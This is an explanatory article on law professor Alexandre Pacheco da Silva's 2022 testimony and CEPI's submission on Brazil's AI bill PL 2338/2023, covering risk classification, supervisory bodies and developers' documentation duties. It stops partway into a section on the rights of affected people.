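# Alexandre Pacheco da Silva on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

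## Who is Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, and what has he said about Brazil's AI bill?

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva is a Brazilian law professor who works on the regulation of technology. He has taught since 2012 at FGV Direito SP, the São Paulo law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, where he coordinates the Centre for Teaching and Research in Innovation (CEPI). According to his staff page, *Alexandre Pacheco da Silva*, he earned a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in law and development at the school, and a doctorate in science and technology policy at the State University of Campinas. He teaches digital law, data protection, technology contracts, intellectual property and startup financing, and he founded a laboratory at the school on new technology companies. His interest in young companies is relevant here because his argument for firm rules rests partly on how they spend their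 money.

Brazil has no general law on AI. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) would create one. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In May 2022, Pacheco da Silva testified to the commission of jurists whose draft became the bill. The following month, CEPI sent the commission a written submission together with IP.rec, a law and technology research institute in Recife. A general web search for his name found no interview, article or press quotation in which he comments on PL 2338/2023 itself, though newspaper archives may hold one. This account of his views is therefore based on what he asked for before the bill was written.

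### The bill from 2019 to December 2026

PL 2338/2023 followed three earlier bills, PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021, which each aimed to set principles and guidelines for developing and using AI. In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists, chaired by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, to draft a *substitutivo* (substitute), a single text that could replace all three. The commission held public hearings in late April and mid-May 2022 and took written contributions until 10 June.

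Senator Rodrigo Pacheco (no known relation), then president of the Senate, introduced the resulting bill in May 2023. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) proposed general national rules for the development, implementation and responsible use of AI systems, with the aims of protecting fundamental rights and guaranteeing safe and reliable systems.

The Senate sent the bill to a temporary committee on AI chaired by Senator Carlos Viana. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, the member who reports on a bill and proposes the wording for a vote. He called a hearing on the jurists' final report, and his office presented a substitute text on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio, finished its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) on 8 May and explained in it that the short deadline for comments had led its staff to cover only a few points. By 18 June, proposed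 amendments were numbered up to 55, according to the committee's agenda for that day, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). Viana then postponed a vote planned for July, the news site Brasil de Fato reported.

The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Soon afterwards, Vilela wrote in BSB Capital that it would ban some systems outright, such as those that select and attack targets without human intervention and those that predict crimes.

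The rapporteur in the Chamber is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from the state of Paraíba. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named him in that role in August 2026. A vote seemed close in June, but on 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed it. Motta said that deputies were still drafting the text and that progress depended on talking with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The unfinished text was Ribeiro's report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta had a practical reason to want those talks first, because if the Chamber amends a Senate bill, it returns to the Senate, and senators can reject the changes.

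By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as having no general law to follow while facing the electoral court's immediate requirements for the 2026 campaign.

The elections have passed, but no vote on the AI bill had been reported by 4 December. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still treated the bill as pending in the Chamber on 5 November. In the week of 4 December, deputies approved a different technology bill, on competition among large digital platforms, which now goes to the Senate, as Vilanova (2026) reported in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*. The two bills are easy to confuse, especially because Ribeiro is involved in both.

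It is uncertain what Aguinaldo Ribeiro's text on AI will contain. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) described him as a supporter of looser obligations for the technology sector. The article is sharply critical of him and deals mainly with the competition bill, so it gives a hint of his direction but little information about the wording. On 3 December he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a panel on legal aspects of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026).

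Some terms recur throughout the debate:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Excessive risk | The class of uses that the bill prohibits or tightly restricts |
| High risk | The class of uses that the bill allows under extra duties |
| Provider and operator | In the 2023 text, whoever develops or supplies an AI system, and whoever uses it in an activity; later texts rename and divide these roles |
| Affected person | Someone about whom an AI system decides, predicts or recommends, whether or not that person uses it |
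| Algorithmic impact assessment | A documented study of a system's risks to rights and of the measures taken against them |
| LGPD | Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 |
| ANPD | Brazil's data protection authority |
| SIA | The National System for AI Regulation and Governance, a network of regulators that appears in the text the Senate passed |

### His testimony and the joint submission

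His only known statements to the commission in his own voice are from the morning of 12 May 2022, when he spoke by video link on Panel 8 of the hearings. The panel covered the design of reliable AI: safety, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes and transcript of that day, contains his prepared speech and a shorter reply to questions from Juliano Maranhão, the commission member who moderated the panel.

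Cordeiro's *Por que é importante regular a inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an interview with another panellist for the São Paulo school Insper, lists Marina Feferbaum as the panel's FGV speaker instead of Pacheco da Silva. Feferbaum coordinates CEPI with him, and Cordeiro may have worked from an earlier programme. The official transcript shows that Pacheco da Silva spoke, since it lists him among the participants and prints the speech under his name.

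The other item is an institutional text, IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas* (2022). A CEPI researcher emailed it to the commission on 10 June 2022, the last day for contributions, and copied Pacheco da Silva. Its credits name him and Feferbaum as CEPI's coordinators and list eight other people as CEPI's team. Unlike IP.rec's two coordinators, he and Feferbaum are not also listed as team members. It is therefore unclear how much of the text he drafted himself, and it is safer to read it as CEPI's position under his coordination.

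The two texts also differ in places. For instance, in his testimony he wanted the law to encourage companies to set up ethics committees, whereas the joint submission would require some organisations to have them.

Both documents address the earlier bills and the draft that the jurists had yet to write, so neither counts as a comment on an article of PL 2338/2023.

### Why he thought principles were not enough

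Pacheco da Silva's testimony centered on AI decisions that harm people and seem unfair. He listed forms this harm can take, drawing on a 2020 paper on fairness checklists by Madaio, Stark, Vaughan and Wallach. They included lost opportunities, unequal shares of resources, the reinforcement of negative stereotypes and the under-representation of whole groups. Developers have tools that can detect some of the bias behind these results. But Brazilian law protects trade secrets, which makes it hard for anyone outside the company to understand how a decision was made. He considered that protection fair, and wanted a law that would push developers to use the tools without removing it.

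Pacheco da Silva told the commission that a bill made mainly of principles would fail to make developers invest in bias detection as quickly as the public now expects, because principles are abstract and general. A company can sincerely endorse non-discrimination and still have no particular test to run and no deadline for running it.

Large firms may have their own motive for this spending, which the transcript gives as *custos habitacionais*, "housing costs". This is almost certainly a slip for *custos reputacionais*, "reputational costs", since only that reading makes sense of the passage. A young company has less reputation to lose and several reasons to delay the spending, mainly that it wants to improve its product first. Suppose a startup sells software that ranks job applicants. Better rankings win it customers this year, while a bias test costs money now and may win it none. This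 is also why he doubted that self-regulation alone could be enough. He did not see reputational costs large enough to move every company in the market.

This argument about incentives is plausible, though he offered no figures on what Brazilian companies of any size spend on detecting bias. It is also narrower than it may first appear, because he called principles fundamental and objected only to a law that stops there. He proposed a public authority to set levels of risk, duties to document how systems work, and incentives for internal governance. But he did not tell the commission whether small firms should have the same duties as large companies. This omission is awkward because, if small firms are the most likely to skip detecting bias, a rule that changes behaviour has to reach them.

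Diogo Cortiz of the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, who sat on the same panel, saw detailed rules as difficult because AI is a field with many techniques. In his view, a measure of bias that works for images may not work for language, and a requirement that suits one technique could be impossible to meet with another. He compared over-specific regulation to a technical standard that fixes the number of power sockets per square metre. He thought a general law would have to stay broad and might end up much like the principles that companies and international organisations already publish.

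Pacheco da Silva agreed in his reply that a general framework must contain principles, but he still wanted concrete rules specifying which information developers must collect, with room for each sector to add its own requirements. This partly answers the objection, because a law can require a company to record which tests it ran without prescribing the tests. Someone must still decide which records are useful for very different systems.

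He was not alone in finding principles insufficient. Earlier that morning, Jamila Venturini of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales had told the commission that declarations of principle could not guarantee protection against the risks of AI. Claudia Lima Marques, one of the jurists, opened the afternoon session by asking whether principles alone would be enough. Because several people raised the question, the concrete duties in the later bill do not show that his testimony led to them.

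A month later, IP.rec and CEPI made a similar criticism of PL 21/2020, in the version numbered 21-A/2020. They accepted that many people considered an AI law urgent, but warned against drafting one just to have one. They argued that a dedicated law should settle doubts and fill gaps left by other laws, which would require a more mature debate and a text that went beyond general principles. They foresaw some conflicts between the bill and existing law, but thought the courts could resolve them, if slowly.

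In their objections to PL 21-A/2020, they said the bills' general definition of AI was inadequate for the range of systems it had to cover. They also thought the text heavily emphasized AI's benefits, and they insisted that anyone using a system should be able to prove its benefits, since speed and efficiency don't justify deploying it indefinitely. On duties and civil liability, they complained that the bill didn't identify the facts that would make a company or a creator of AI responsible.

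That last complaint comes closest to Pacheco da Silva's own, but he had asked what would make a developer spend money on preventing harm, while IP.rec and CEPI started from the purpose of a statute and what it must add to existing law. They also wanted the principle banning discrimination rewritten to allow positive discrimination, so that AI could serve affirmative action policies for historically disadvantaged groups.

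## How should AI systems be classified by risk, and who should supervise them?

Pacheco da Silva's first proposal to the commission was to create an authority that would set criteria for assessing the risk of AI systems and sort them into levels, the highest being unacceptable risk. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he meant this level for systems whose characteristics make them unready to enter the market. His meaning is somewhat unclear, because a system that isn't ready today could enter later once its developer has fixed it, whereas the bill that followed prohibits certain uses however well the system works.

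### The case for a public authority

The authority would also validate measures that companies had already tried with success. He mentioned AI Fairness 360, a private company's set of software tools for detecting bias, along with the Oxford Standards for AI Governance and a governance model from Singapore's government. He found these projects very interesting, but he wanted a standard way of identifying and handling risks so that people could compare measures and society would have indicators to follow.

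Suppose two banks test their lending software for bias. One compares how often the software approves men and women, and the other compares how often it wrongly rejects them. Both can report a good result, and outsiders can't tell which software is fairer. An authority could require both banks to report the same measure.

Pacheco da Silva doubted that reputation alone would motivate every company, but his plan still gave companies a large role. They would invent and test the measures, and the authority would decide which ones count. That would suit a field where the best methods change quickly, though it depends on the authority having staff who can judge them.

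During the morning he became more convinced that this body should be public. He first said that it didn't have to be, although a public one would have several advantages. Later in the speech he thought it important that it be public, and in the closing debate he called a public authority fundamental. He never listed the advantages, but one follows from his argument about incentives. A company that ignores its reputation will also ignore a voluntary private certifier, so a private body could reach that company only if the law forced the company to use it.

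### One classification for all sectors, or one for each?

Diogo Cortiz thought rules should address particular applications instead of AI as a whole, because their risks differ so much. A system used in a migration process carries a serious risk, while one that balances the teams in a football video game carries much less. He compared this with energy, where a household may install solar panels but not enrich uranium.

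Rodolfo Avelino, who teaches at Insper, also wanted the law to sort systems by how critical they are. For example, he considered software that suggests songs less critical than software that supports a judge's decision. He wanted systems in sensitive areas to pass an evaluation before they were used. Cortiz, however, thought that recommendation systems, which seem trivial to most people, might pose the greatest risks to individuals and their inner lives. So even if people agree to classify systems by application, somebody still has to decide how to classify each application and be able to revise that decision.

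Juliano Maranhão, the moderator, asked Pacheco da Silva whether one general classification of risks was possible or whether medicine, telecommunications and education should each have their own. Article 8 of PL 21/2020, one of the bills before the commission, already left regulation to sector bodies with technical competence, according to the summary in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024).

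Pacheco da Silva replied with his proposal for a common core of required information, to which sectors could add. He thought it would help show which good practices work everywhere and which suit only one sector. But he did not directly answer Maranhão's question about classes of risk. For example, if a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, his answer doesn't settle whether the general authority or the health regulator should classify it as high risk.

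The joint submission favoured sector-specific rules more strongly. IP.rec e CEPI FGV Direito SP argued that education, work and health each need their own rules, and recommended discussing the risks of each type of use separately. They wanted special protection for patients' data, and legal certainty for companies that reuse sensitive data to train AI. Government use of AI to design and carry out public policies would also have its own rules, as government use of personal data already does under the LGPD.

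Sector rules can draw on people who know the field, but they leave gaps and overlaps. Software that screens job applicants for a hospital falls under both work and health, and a chatbot that any shop can buy belongs to no obvious sector. A general list avoids some of these problems, but its wording is broad enough to cover harmless systems too.

### The risk classes in the bill

The 2023 text uses one list for the whole economy and sorts systems by what people use them for, as Cortiz advises.

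| Class | Uses in the 2023 text | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk, prohibited (Article 14) | Subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves; exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people; illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public bodies | Nobody may deploy or use the system |
| Excessive risk, restricted (Article 15) | Continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces for public security | Police need a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation |
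| High risk (Article 17) | Fourteen purposes, including critical infrastructure, education, hiring, essential services, credit scoring, emergency response, justice, self-driving vehicles, health, biometric identification, policing and border control | Extra duties, including an algorithmic impact assessment |

The prohibitions in Article 14 resemble the unacceptable risk level that Pacheco da Silva proposed, but many others also asked for one. On the afternoon of his testimony, the jurist Claudia Lima Marques told the hearing that there was already a consensus against putting AI systems on the market that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerable groups. She also recommended learning from the European Union's proposed regulation.

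Under Article 13, the provider makes the initial classification by carrying out a preliminary risk assessment before putting a system on the market or into service, and keeps a record of it. This is hard to reconcile with Pacheco da Silva's doubts about self-regulation. The startup from the previous section, for example, sells software for ranking job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the startup should classify its product as high risk and accept the extra duties, but it would save money by describing the product as a simple tool for organising CVs.

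Pacheco's bill offers some protection against companies' wrong risk assessments. The authority can reclassify a system after notifying the provider, order an impact assessment during an investigation and punish a false or incomplete preliminary assessment. However, Article 22 requires companies to notify the authority only of systems they have assessed as high risk. If a company wrongly rates its system below that level, it can keep the record in its own files, and the authority would depend on complaints, incidents or its own inspections to find the mistake. Avelino's idea of evaluating systems before use would have closed much of this gap, but it would need many more inspectors and could delay harmless products.

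Article 18 also lets the authority update both lists by identifying new cases that meet at least one of nine criteria. Some criteria are demanding, such as harm that is irreversible or hard to reverse, but others are very broad. One covers any system that could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service, which could include much ordinary software. Before changing the lists, the authority must consult the sector's regulator if there is one, hold a public consultation and a public hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

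This comes close to the authority Pacheco da Silva described, since a public body would keep adjusting the levels of risk. But he wanted the authority to define the levels, whereas in the bill Congress writes the initial lists and the authority adds to them. Starting from a list in the law gives companies more certainty, but it also lets senators and deputies bargain over individual entries.

*Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), in Brasil de Fato, reports that the Senate's AI committee approved its version by a symbolic vote, without a roll call, after the party groups reached an agreement. In the final negotiations, senators took the systems that social networks use to select and recommend content off the high-risk list. The 2023 text had not included these systems, but a later draft had added them. In 2022, Cortiz had singled them out as possibly the most dangerous for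 individuals.

Other entries became stricter. In the 2023 text, software that estimates a person's risk of committing a crime or reoffending was high risk, so police could use it if they met extra duties. Article 13 of the text the Senate passed prohibits such predictions when they rest on someone's personality traits or past behaviour. The Senate text also bans autonomous weapons, which the 2023 text did not mention. Article 14 contains the new high-risk list.

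### Facial recognition by the police

In their joint submission, IP.rec and CEPI asked that the law treat facial recognition by security forces and the criminal justice system as at least high risk, because the technology had repeatedly led to wrongful arrests and convictions, mainly of Black people and other historically disadvantaged groups. They noted that such harms had led others to call for a ban. They did not ask for one themselves, but the words "at least" left the commission free to go further than a high-risk classification.

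Others at the hearings went further. Jamila Venturini cited Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, who supported a moratorium on facial recognition because of its effects on privacy, expression and association.

The 2023 text meets the submission's minimum in two ways. Article 17 puts biometric identification systems on the high-risk list, which would include a system that a detective uses to compare a crime-scene photograph with a database of faces. Article 15 is stricter about cameras that continuously identify people in public spaces. Police may use them only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to look for victims or missing people, or when someone is caught in the act.

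Even in those cases, police would need a judge's authorisation connected to an individual prosecution, and a separate federal law that permits the use. Until Congress passed that law, Article 15 would work much like the moratorium Venturini described. The law would also have to require an officer to review the system's match before acting against the person identified. This review addresses the risk of wrongful arrests, although an officer who trusts the software too much may confirm its mistake.

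The text the Senate passed still starts from a prohibition on real-time remote identification in public spaces, but its Article 13 lists the exceptions itself. They now include recapturing escaped defendants and carrying out arrest warrants. The warrant exception is broad, because Brazilian police commonly use camera systems to search crowds for people with outstanding warrants. The use remains in the strictest part of the bill, so the submission's minimum is still met, but in practice police could do more than under the 2023 text.

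### The ANPD and the SIA

IP.rec and CEPI asked the commission to consider whether Brazil needed a new body to supervise AI or could use an existing one. One possibility was to turn the ANPD into a full regulatory agency with a specialised AI directorate. Whichever body Congress chose, they wanted it to have guaranteed revenue, independence in its decisions and participation from different sectors of society.

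Under Article 32 of the 2023 text, the executive would designate a competent authority to apply the law, issue rules, inspect companies and punish them. Article 33 makes this authority the central body for the law. Under Article 34, it would coordinate with sector regulators and keep a permanent forum with them. A sector regulator running a sandbox (a supervised trial in which companies test products under relaxed rules) would have to inform the authority, which could comment.

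These articles do not guarantee the supervisor revenue or independent decisions. Article 4 requires only that it be a body or entity of the federal administration, so a government could have chosen a department inside a ministry to supervise that same government's police forces and welfare agencies. For the joint submission, this is the weakest part of the 2023 text, because two of the submission's three conditions are missing and public consultations only partly meet the third.

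The same articles take company size into account, a question Pacheco da Silva had left open. The authority may set different conditions and requirements for micro and small businesses and for startups, and the text sets no explicit limit on how much these may differ. If the authority excused startups from testing for bias, it would remove the pressure to spend money on testing from the companies he thought most likely to put it off.

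The text the Senate passed names the ANPD. Its Article 45 creates the SIA, with the ANPD as coordinator, and divides the work as follows:

- **Sector regulators** write and enforce AI rules in their own fields. The Central Bank, for example, would supervise a bank's lending software.
- **The ANPD** issues general rules and coordinates the regulators. It also has full powers to regulate, inspect and punish where an activity has no sector regulator.
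- **A permanent council** brings the regulators together, and a committee of experts and scientists advises the system.

This is a mixed answer to Maranhão's question, because the law contains a general list of risks and sector bodies apply much of it. It is compatible with Pacheco da Silva's closing answer and with the submission's preference for sector rules. The difficult cases will be systems used in more than one sector. Hiring software sold to banks, hospitals and shops could fall under several regulators or mainly under the ANPD, and companies will want to know which before they launch.

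In September 2025, after the Senate vote, the federal government turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency through a provisional measure, a decree with immediate legal force. IP.rec and CEPI had suggested this in their submission three years earlier, but there is no sign that the submission influenced the government. The government made the change while giving the ANPD the job of enforcing a new law on protecting children online, and the timing suggests that law was the reason.

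Agency status provides some of the independence they wanted. Under Brazil's 2019 general law on regulatory agencies, an agency makes its own decisions, is not subordinate to any ministry and has directors with fixed terms. It also has financial autonomy, but this is weaker than a guaranteed source of revenue, because an agency can control its own spending and still depend on the annual federal budget for the money.

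The SIA may also need a law of its own. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported that the AI bill was due back on the Chamber's agenda together with a complementary bill from the executive that creates the SIA. The separate bill is probably needed because, under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies or set their duties, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. The 2023 text largely avoided the problem by letting the executive designate the authority. If Congress created the SIA through the senator's bill alone, a company fined by the ANPD could argue in court that the ANPD had no valid power to fine it.

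Aguinaldo Ribeiro could still change the risk lists or the division of work in the Chamber's version.

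## What should developers have to document, and who should see it?

An authority that sorts AI systems by risk needs to know how they work, but most of that knowledge stays inside the companies that build them. Pacheco da Silva spent the longest part of his testimony on this problem. He wanted a law that would make developers record what they do without exposing their trade secrets.

### Two kinds of transparency

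According to the Senado Federal transcript, he separated transparency about the data a system uses from transparency about how it reaches a decision. For example, the startup that sells software for ranking job applicants is open about its data if it tells people that the software reads CVs and that it trained the software on past hiring decisions. To be open about decisions, it would also have to show how the software turns a CV into a score.

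Pacheco da Silva thought there had been significant progress on data, although things were far from ideal, and that many companies did not much resist disclosing it. The controversy was over explaining how models reach decisions. This is difficult partly because models work from correlations that even specialists sometimes can't explain, and partly because companies can treat a model's workings as a trade secret.

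He offered no evidence for the claim about data, and it is less plausible now than when he made it. Since 2022, generative AI has made training data one of the things companies least like to disclose, because newspapers, writers and artists want payment for their work. The Senate's version of the bill would require developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used.

Pacheco da Silva thought it fair for companies to treat how their models make decisions as a trade secret, so he focused instead on what developers did to prevent harm. A company can usually describe its tests for bias without revealing how its product works.

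### The record he wanted

He proposed a legal duty to keep internal reports with restricted circulation. They would cover:

- **The system:** the models used, training records, tests, performance measures and trials with users.
- **The data:** where it came from, its characteristics, how well it represents vulnerable groups and what the developer did to it.
- **The prevention of harm:** tests for bias, improvements to the data and techniques for reducing bias.

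The record would help when someone who finds a decision unfair asks a court whether it was also illegal. A developer could also use it to show good faith and care, which Pacheco da Silva wanted the law to count towards reducing the developer's liability.

This gives companies the financial motive that he thought principles didn't provide, since spending on tests now could make a lawsuit cheaper later. But the record can also hurt the company that keeps it. If the startup finds that its software favours men and sells it anyway, the file proves that it knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise running fewer tests, so the duty would have to require certain tests, or at least make companies record that they ran none.

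Fernanda Viégas, a Google researcher and Harvard professor who spoke before Pacheco da Silva, also wanted documentation. She said that people reuse datasets and models across projects with almost no record of their biases and limitations, and that regulation could help a lot. Her example was Google's Model Cards, short documents that describe a model's origin, purpose and limitations. Pacheco da Silva called this part of her talk central to what regulation could contribute. Google already had such a format, so a legal duty to document models would probably cost it less than it would cost a startup.

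Reuse of other companies' models also complicates his proposal. Rodolfo Avelino warned the same panel that small and medium-sized companies would depend on AI services from a few large suppliers. If the startup builds its software on a bought model, it can record its own tests but not how the supplier trained the model. A duty that covers only the final seller would leave that training undocumented.

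### Two ways to inform the authority

Pacheco da Silva described two ways a developer could give this information to a public authority. The developer could disclose everything about the system, with the authority promising confidentiality. Or it could describe in general terms how the system works and give much more detail on the measures it took against bias and other problems. He preferred the second approach.

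He gave no worked example. For the startup, the two files might look like this:

| Subject | Everything, in confidence | General description, with full detail on measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Code, settings and the weight of each item in a CV | A page explaining that the software scores CVs against past hiring decisions |
| Training data | Complete details of the database, including which clients supplied the CVs | The number of CVs, the years they cover and the share from women |
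| Tests | All results, with the test CVs | The results that concern bias, with the method used |
| Bias measures | The changed code and each retrained version | What the startup changed, why, what else it tried and what bias remains |
| What a leak would expose | Enough for a rival to copy the product | Mostly the startup's own weaknesses |

His reason was that a promise of confidentiality would not be enough to prevent the damage from a leak. Even if the official who leaked a file were punished, competitors could still use what they had read. The worry is reasonable, because an authority holding files on many companies would attract hackers. But he did not show that the risk is greater than in other fields. Drug companies, for example, already give Brazil's health regulator confidential details of how they make their medicines.

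### Judging a measure without seeing the system

The general description works only if the authority can judge an anti-bias measure without seeing the system itself. Suppose the startup tests its software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and the software recommends 250 men and 150 women for interview. The startup finds that it penalises career gaps, which are more common among mothers. After the startup removes career gaps from the data and retrains the software, it recommends 240 men and 210 women.

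The authority would learn from the general description that a woman's chance of an interview rose from 60% of a man's to about 88%. It could compare this with other companies' results and decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable. But it couldn't tell whether the software still infers career gaps from job dates, whether the startup chose test CVs that made the result look better, or whether the startup tested the version it sells.

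The authority could answer some of these questions by testing the software. Diogo Cortiz told the panel about methods that compare a model's inputs with its outputs without looking inside it, and likened them to behaviourism in psychology. An inspector could send the startup pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and compare the scores, and the startup would not have to reveal any code.

Full disclosure, however, might help less than it seems to. Viégas told the panel that total transparency doesn't work, because even the experts who build these systems don't fully understand them. An authority with fewer specialists than Google would be unlikely to learn more from the same files.

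His preference therefore seems right for routine reporting, provided the authority can also test systems and demand more information when something goes wrong. His position partly allows this, since he thought some information about the system could help explain a harmful decision, but he did not say who would decide how much information was needed.

### Secrecy under the LGPD

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, already has rules meant to balance explanation and trade secrecy. Article 20 lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests. Its first paragraph requires the company to give clear information on request about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to trade secrets. If the company refuses because of secrecy, the second paragraph lets the ANPD audit for discrimination.

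Maranhão pointed out that the article simply sets explanation against secrecy, and asked whether an AI law should go further. Pacheco da Silva replied that the first paragraph does not require a company to disclose whether it tested its system or did anything to reduce bias. Without that information, an audit could not assess the company's efforts. Auditors might also find different material at each company, making it hard to spot problems that several companies share. He concluded that the rule would be hard to apply without a law that gives these audits the means to work.

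This is the strongest argument in his testimony for a duty to document. An auditor can test the startup's software today, but can't determine which tests the startup ran, if any, before it rejected an applicant two years ago. His reply didn't address how far secrecy should limit what the company tells the applicant herself.

### Documents the public can't read

Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who researches cybersecurity, spoke after him. She supported model cards but objected that people outside the specialist debate would not understand them. She described someone who reads in an advertisement that facial recognition is safer than a password, and then can't open an app because it doesn't recognise her face. That person needs an explanation, and neither the algorithm nor its documentation provides one.

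Pacheco da Silva did not answer this objection. He did not intend his record for the public; it would circulate inside the company, and the authority would receive part of it. IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP came closer to addressing da Hora's concern in their submission a month later. They wanted the law to take into account who would receive information, what those people could understand and how they meant to use it, and they preferred precise, usable information to exhaustive disclosure.

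In the closing debate, Viégas wanted incentives for companies to share what had and hadn't worked against bias. Restricted circulation would also keep other companies from learning from the documentation, so the authority would have to publish at least a summary of what it finds.

### Ethics committees and the hospital comparison

Third, Pacheco da Silva proposed that the law encourage companies to set up internal bodies, such as committees on ethics or technological responsibility. These bodies would help to choose measures against bias, write internal policies, promote diverse teams and check the quality of the records.

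He compared them to research ethics committees, which are well established in health care, and to the hospital committees that review patients' medical records when they investigate errors. A similar committee at the startup could check whether the staff ran the tests described in the file. This would partly make up for the authority's limited view, because committee members could see the whole system.

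The comparison also shows a weakness in his plan, because Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine requires hospitals to have record review committees, while he wanted only to encourage companies to set up committees. The startup that delays bias testing to save money will probably delay a committee too. Da Hora had a different reason for holding those who manage the team and the business much more responsible than the programmers, which was that developers follow instructions and often don't finish the software they start.

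The joint submission made committees compulsory for organisations that mainly develop AI and for those that use it to make decisions that significantly affect people. It required members to be culturally, ethnically and socially diverse, and allowed outsiders to join. Outsiders would help because a committee of only employees may hesitate to delay a product their employer wants to sell.

### Keeping records and assessing impact

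The submission also suggested keeping the database a model uses for a set period, such as two years, and documents on every measure taken against risks for at least two years. Authorities could extend both periods, as they already can for certain internet records under Brazil's 2014 internet law.

Two years may be too short. The Civil Code generally gives people three years to claim compensation for harm, so a company could lawfully delete its file before a rejected applicant sues. But the longer a company keeps a database of CVs, the longer thousands of people's personal data is exposed to theft. Requiring companies to keep the test records longer than the database would reduce this problem.

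IP.rec and CEPI wanted impact assessments before, during and after a system's use. These would cover social, environmental and health effects as well as economic ones, with internal and external checks. Assessment during use matters because a system's effects can change. If the startup's clients begin to hire for different jobs, a test the system passed at launch may no longer be good evidence of its effects.

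The submission was firmer on secrecy than his testimony, though it did not choose between his two routes. It accepted that trade secrets give companies an important advantage, but said they must not justify a lack of transparency or responsibility, particularly in systems that matter to society as a whole.

### The duties in the bill

The 2023 text gives different information to different readers:

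- **The company** keeps the technical documentation. For high-risk systems, Article 19 requires it before launch and throughout use. Article 20 adds records of design decisions, automatic logs, reliability tests and measures against biased data.
- **The authority** receives the preliminary risk assessment and the algorithmic impact assessment under Article 22. Under Article 24, the impact assessment covers how the system works, its known risks, test results, measures against the risks and the risk that remains.
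- **The public** can read the conclusions of the impact assessment under Article 26, without trade secrets. Article 43 puts the public documents in an open database.

This is close to what Pacheco da Silva preferred, because the authority routinely gets an explanation of the system's logic and detailed information on tests and measures, but not the code. The public database goes further than he did. It would mainly help journalists, researchers and consumer groups. The user in da Hora's example, whose app doesn't recognise her, would probably never open it.

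The 2023 text also meets much of the joint submission's request on impact assessments. Article 25 makes them a continuous process throughout the system's life, and Article 23 requires the people who carry them out to have functional independence. The authority may decide when outsiders must do the work. But Articles 19 and 20 do not specify how many years documents must be kept after a system goes out of use.

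On internal governance, the bill's text is closer to his testimony than to the submission. Article 19 requires governance structures and processes but not an ethics committee. Article 30 lets companies write codes of good practice, and the authority can treat joining one as a sign of good faith when it sets penalties.

The Senate made several changes after receiving almost 200 amendments, a total reported by Brasil de Fato (2024):

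| Duty | 2023 text | Text the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers and operators | Developers, distributors and deployers (those who use a system in an activity) |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for providers (Article 13) | Good practice but optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI (Articles 12 and 29) |
| Governance measures | Basic measures for all systems and more for high risk (Articles 19 and 20) | Detailed measures for high risk, listed by role (Article 18) |
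| Technical documentation | The same list for providers and operators (Article 20) | Deployers document the system's use; developers record their governance measures and give deployers the information they need (Article 18) |
| Impact assessment | Compulsory for high risk (Articles 22 to 26) | Still compulsory for high risk, but the duty depends on the company's role (Articles 25 to 28) |
| Trade secrets | Protected in published conclusions and in information about results | Also protected in what developers give deployers |

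It makes sense to divide the duties by role. A hospital that buys the startup's software can't describe how the startup trained it, so the startup should keep that part of the record. But the protection for trade secrets could leave the hospital with too little information to assess the software properly. The Senate text would have been stronger if it had specified what information a developer must always pass on.

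The optional preliminary assessment departs further from his proposal. Hiring software is high risk whether or not the startup assesses it, so the other duties still apply. But if the startup skips the assessment, it leaves no early record of how it classified its product, which would make it harder for inspectors to show that it deliberately avoided those duties.

The Chamber may change these duties again. By 1 October it had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Outside groups have meanwhile worked from the Senate's version. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, used it to explain to companies how the law might affect them. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, sent its own proposed wording, including on governance, to advisers to the Chamber's AI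 committee.

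## What should people affected by AI be able to demand?

People harmed by an AI system might never see the records that Pacheco da Silva wanted, and he told the commission very little about what they could demand. The joint submission covers this in much more detail, so most of the positions on rights in this section come from IP.rec and CEPI.

### The harms he listed

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Pacheco da Silva listed five kinds of harm from the paper by Madaio and colleagues. He gave no examples, so the ones in this table are only illustrations:

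| Harm | Illustration | Is there a decision to appeal against? |
|---|---|---|
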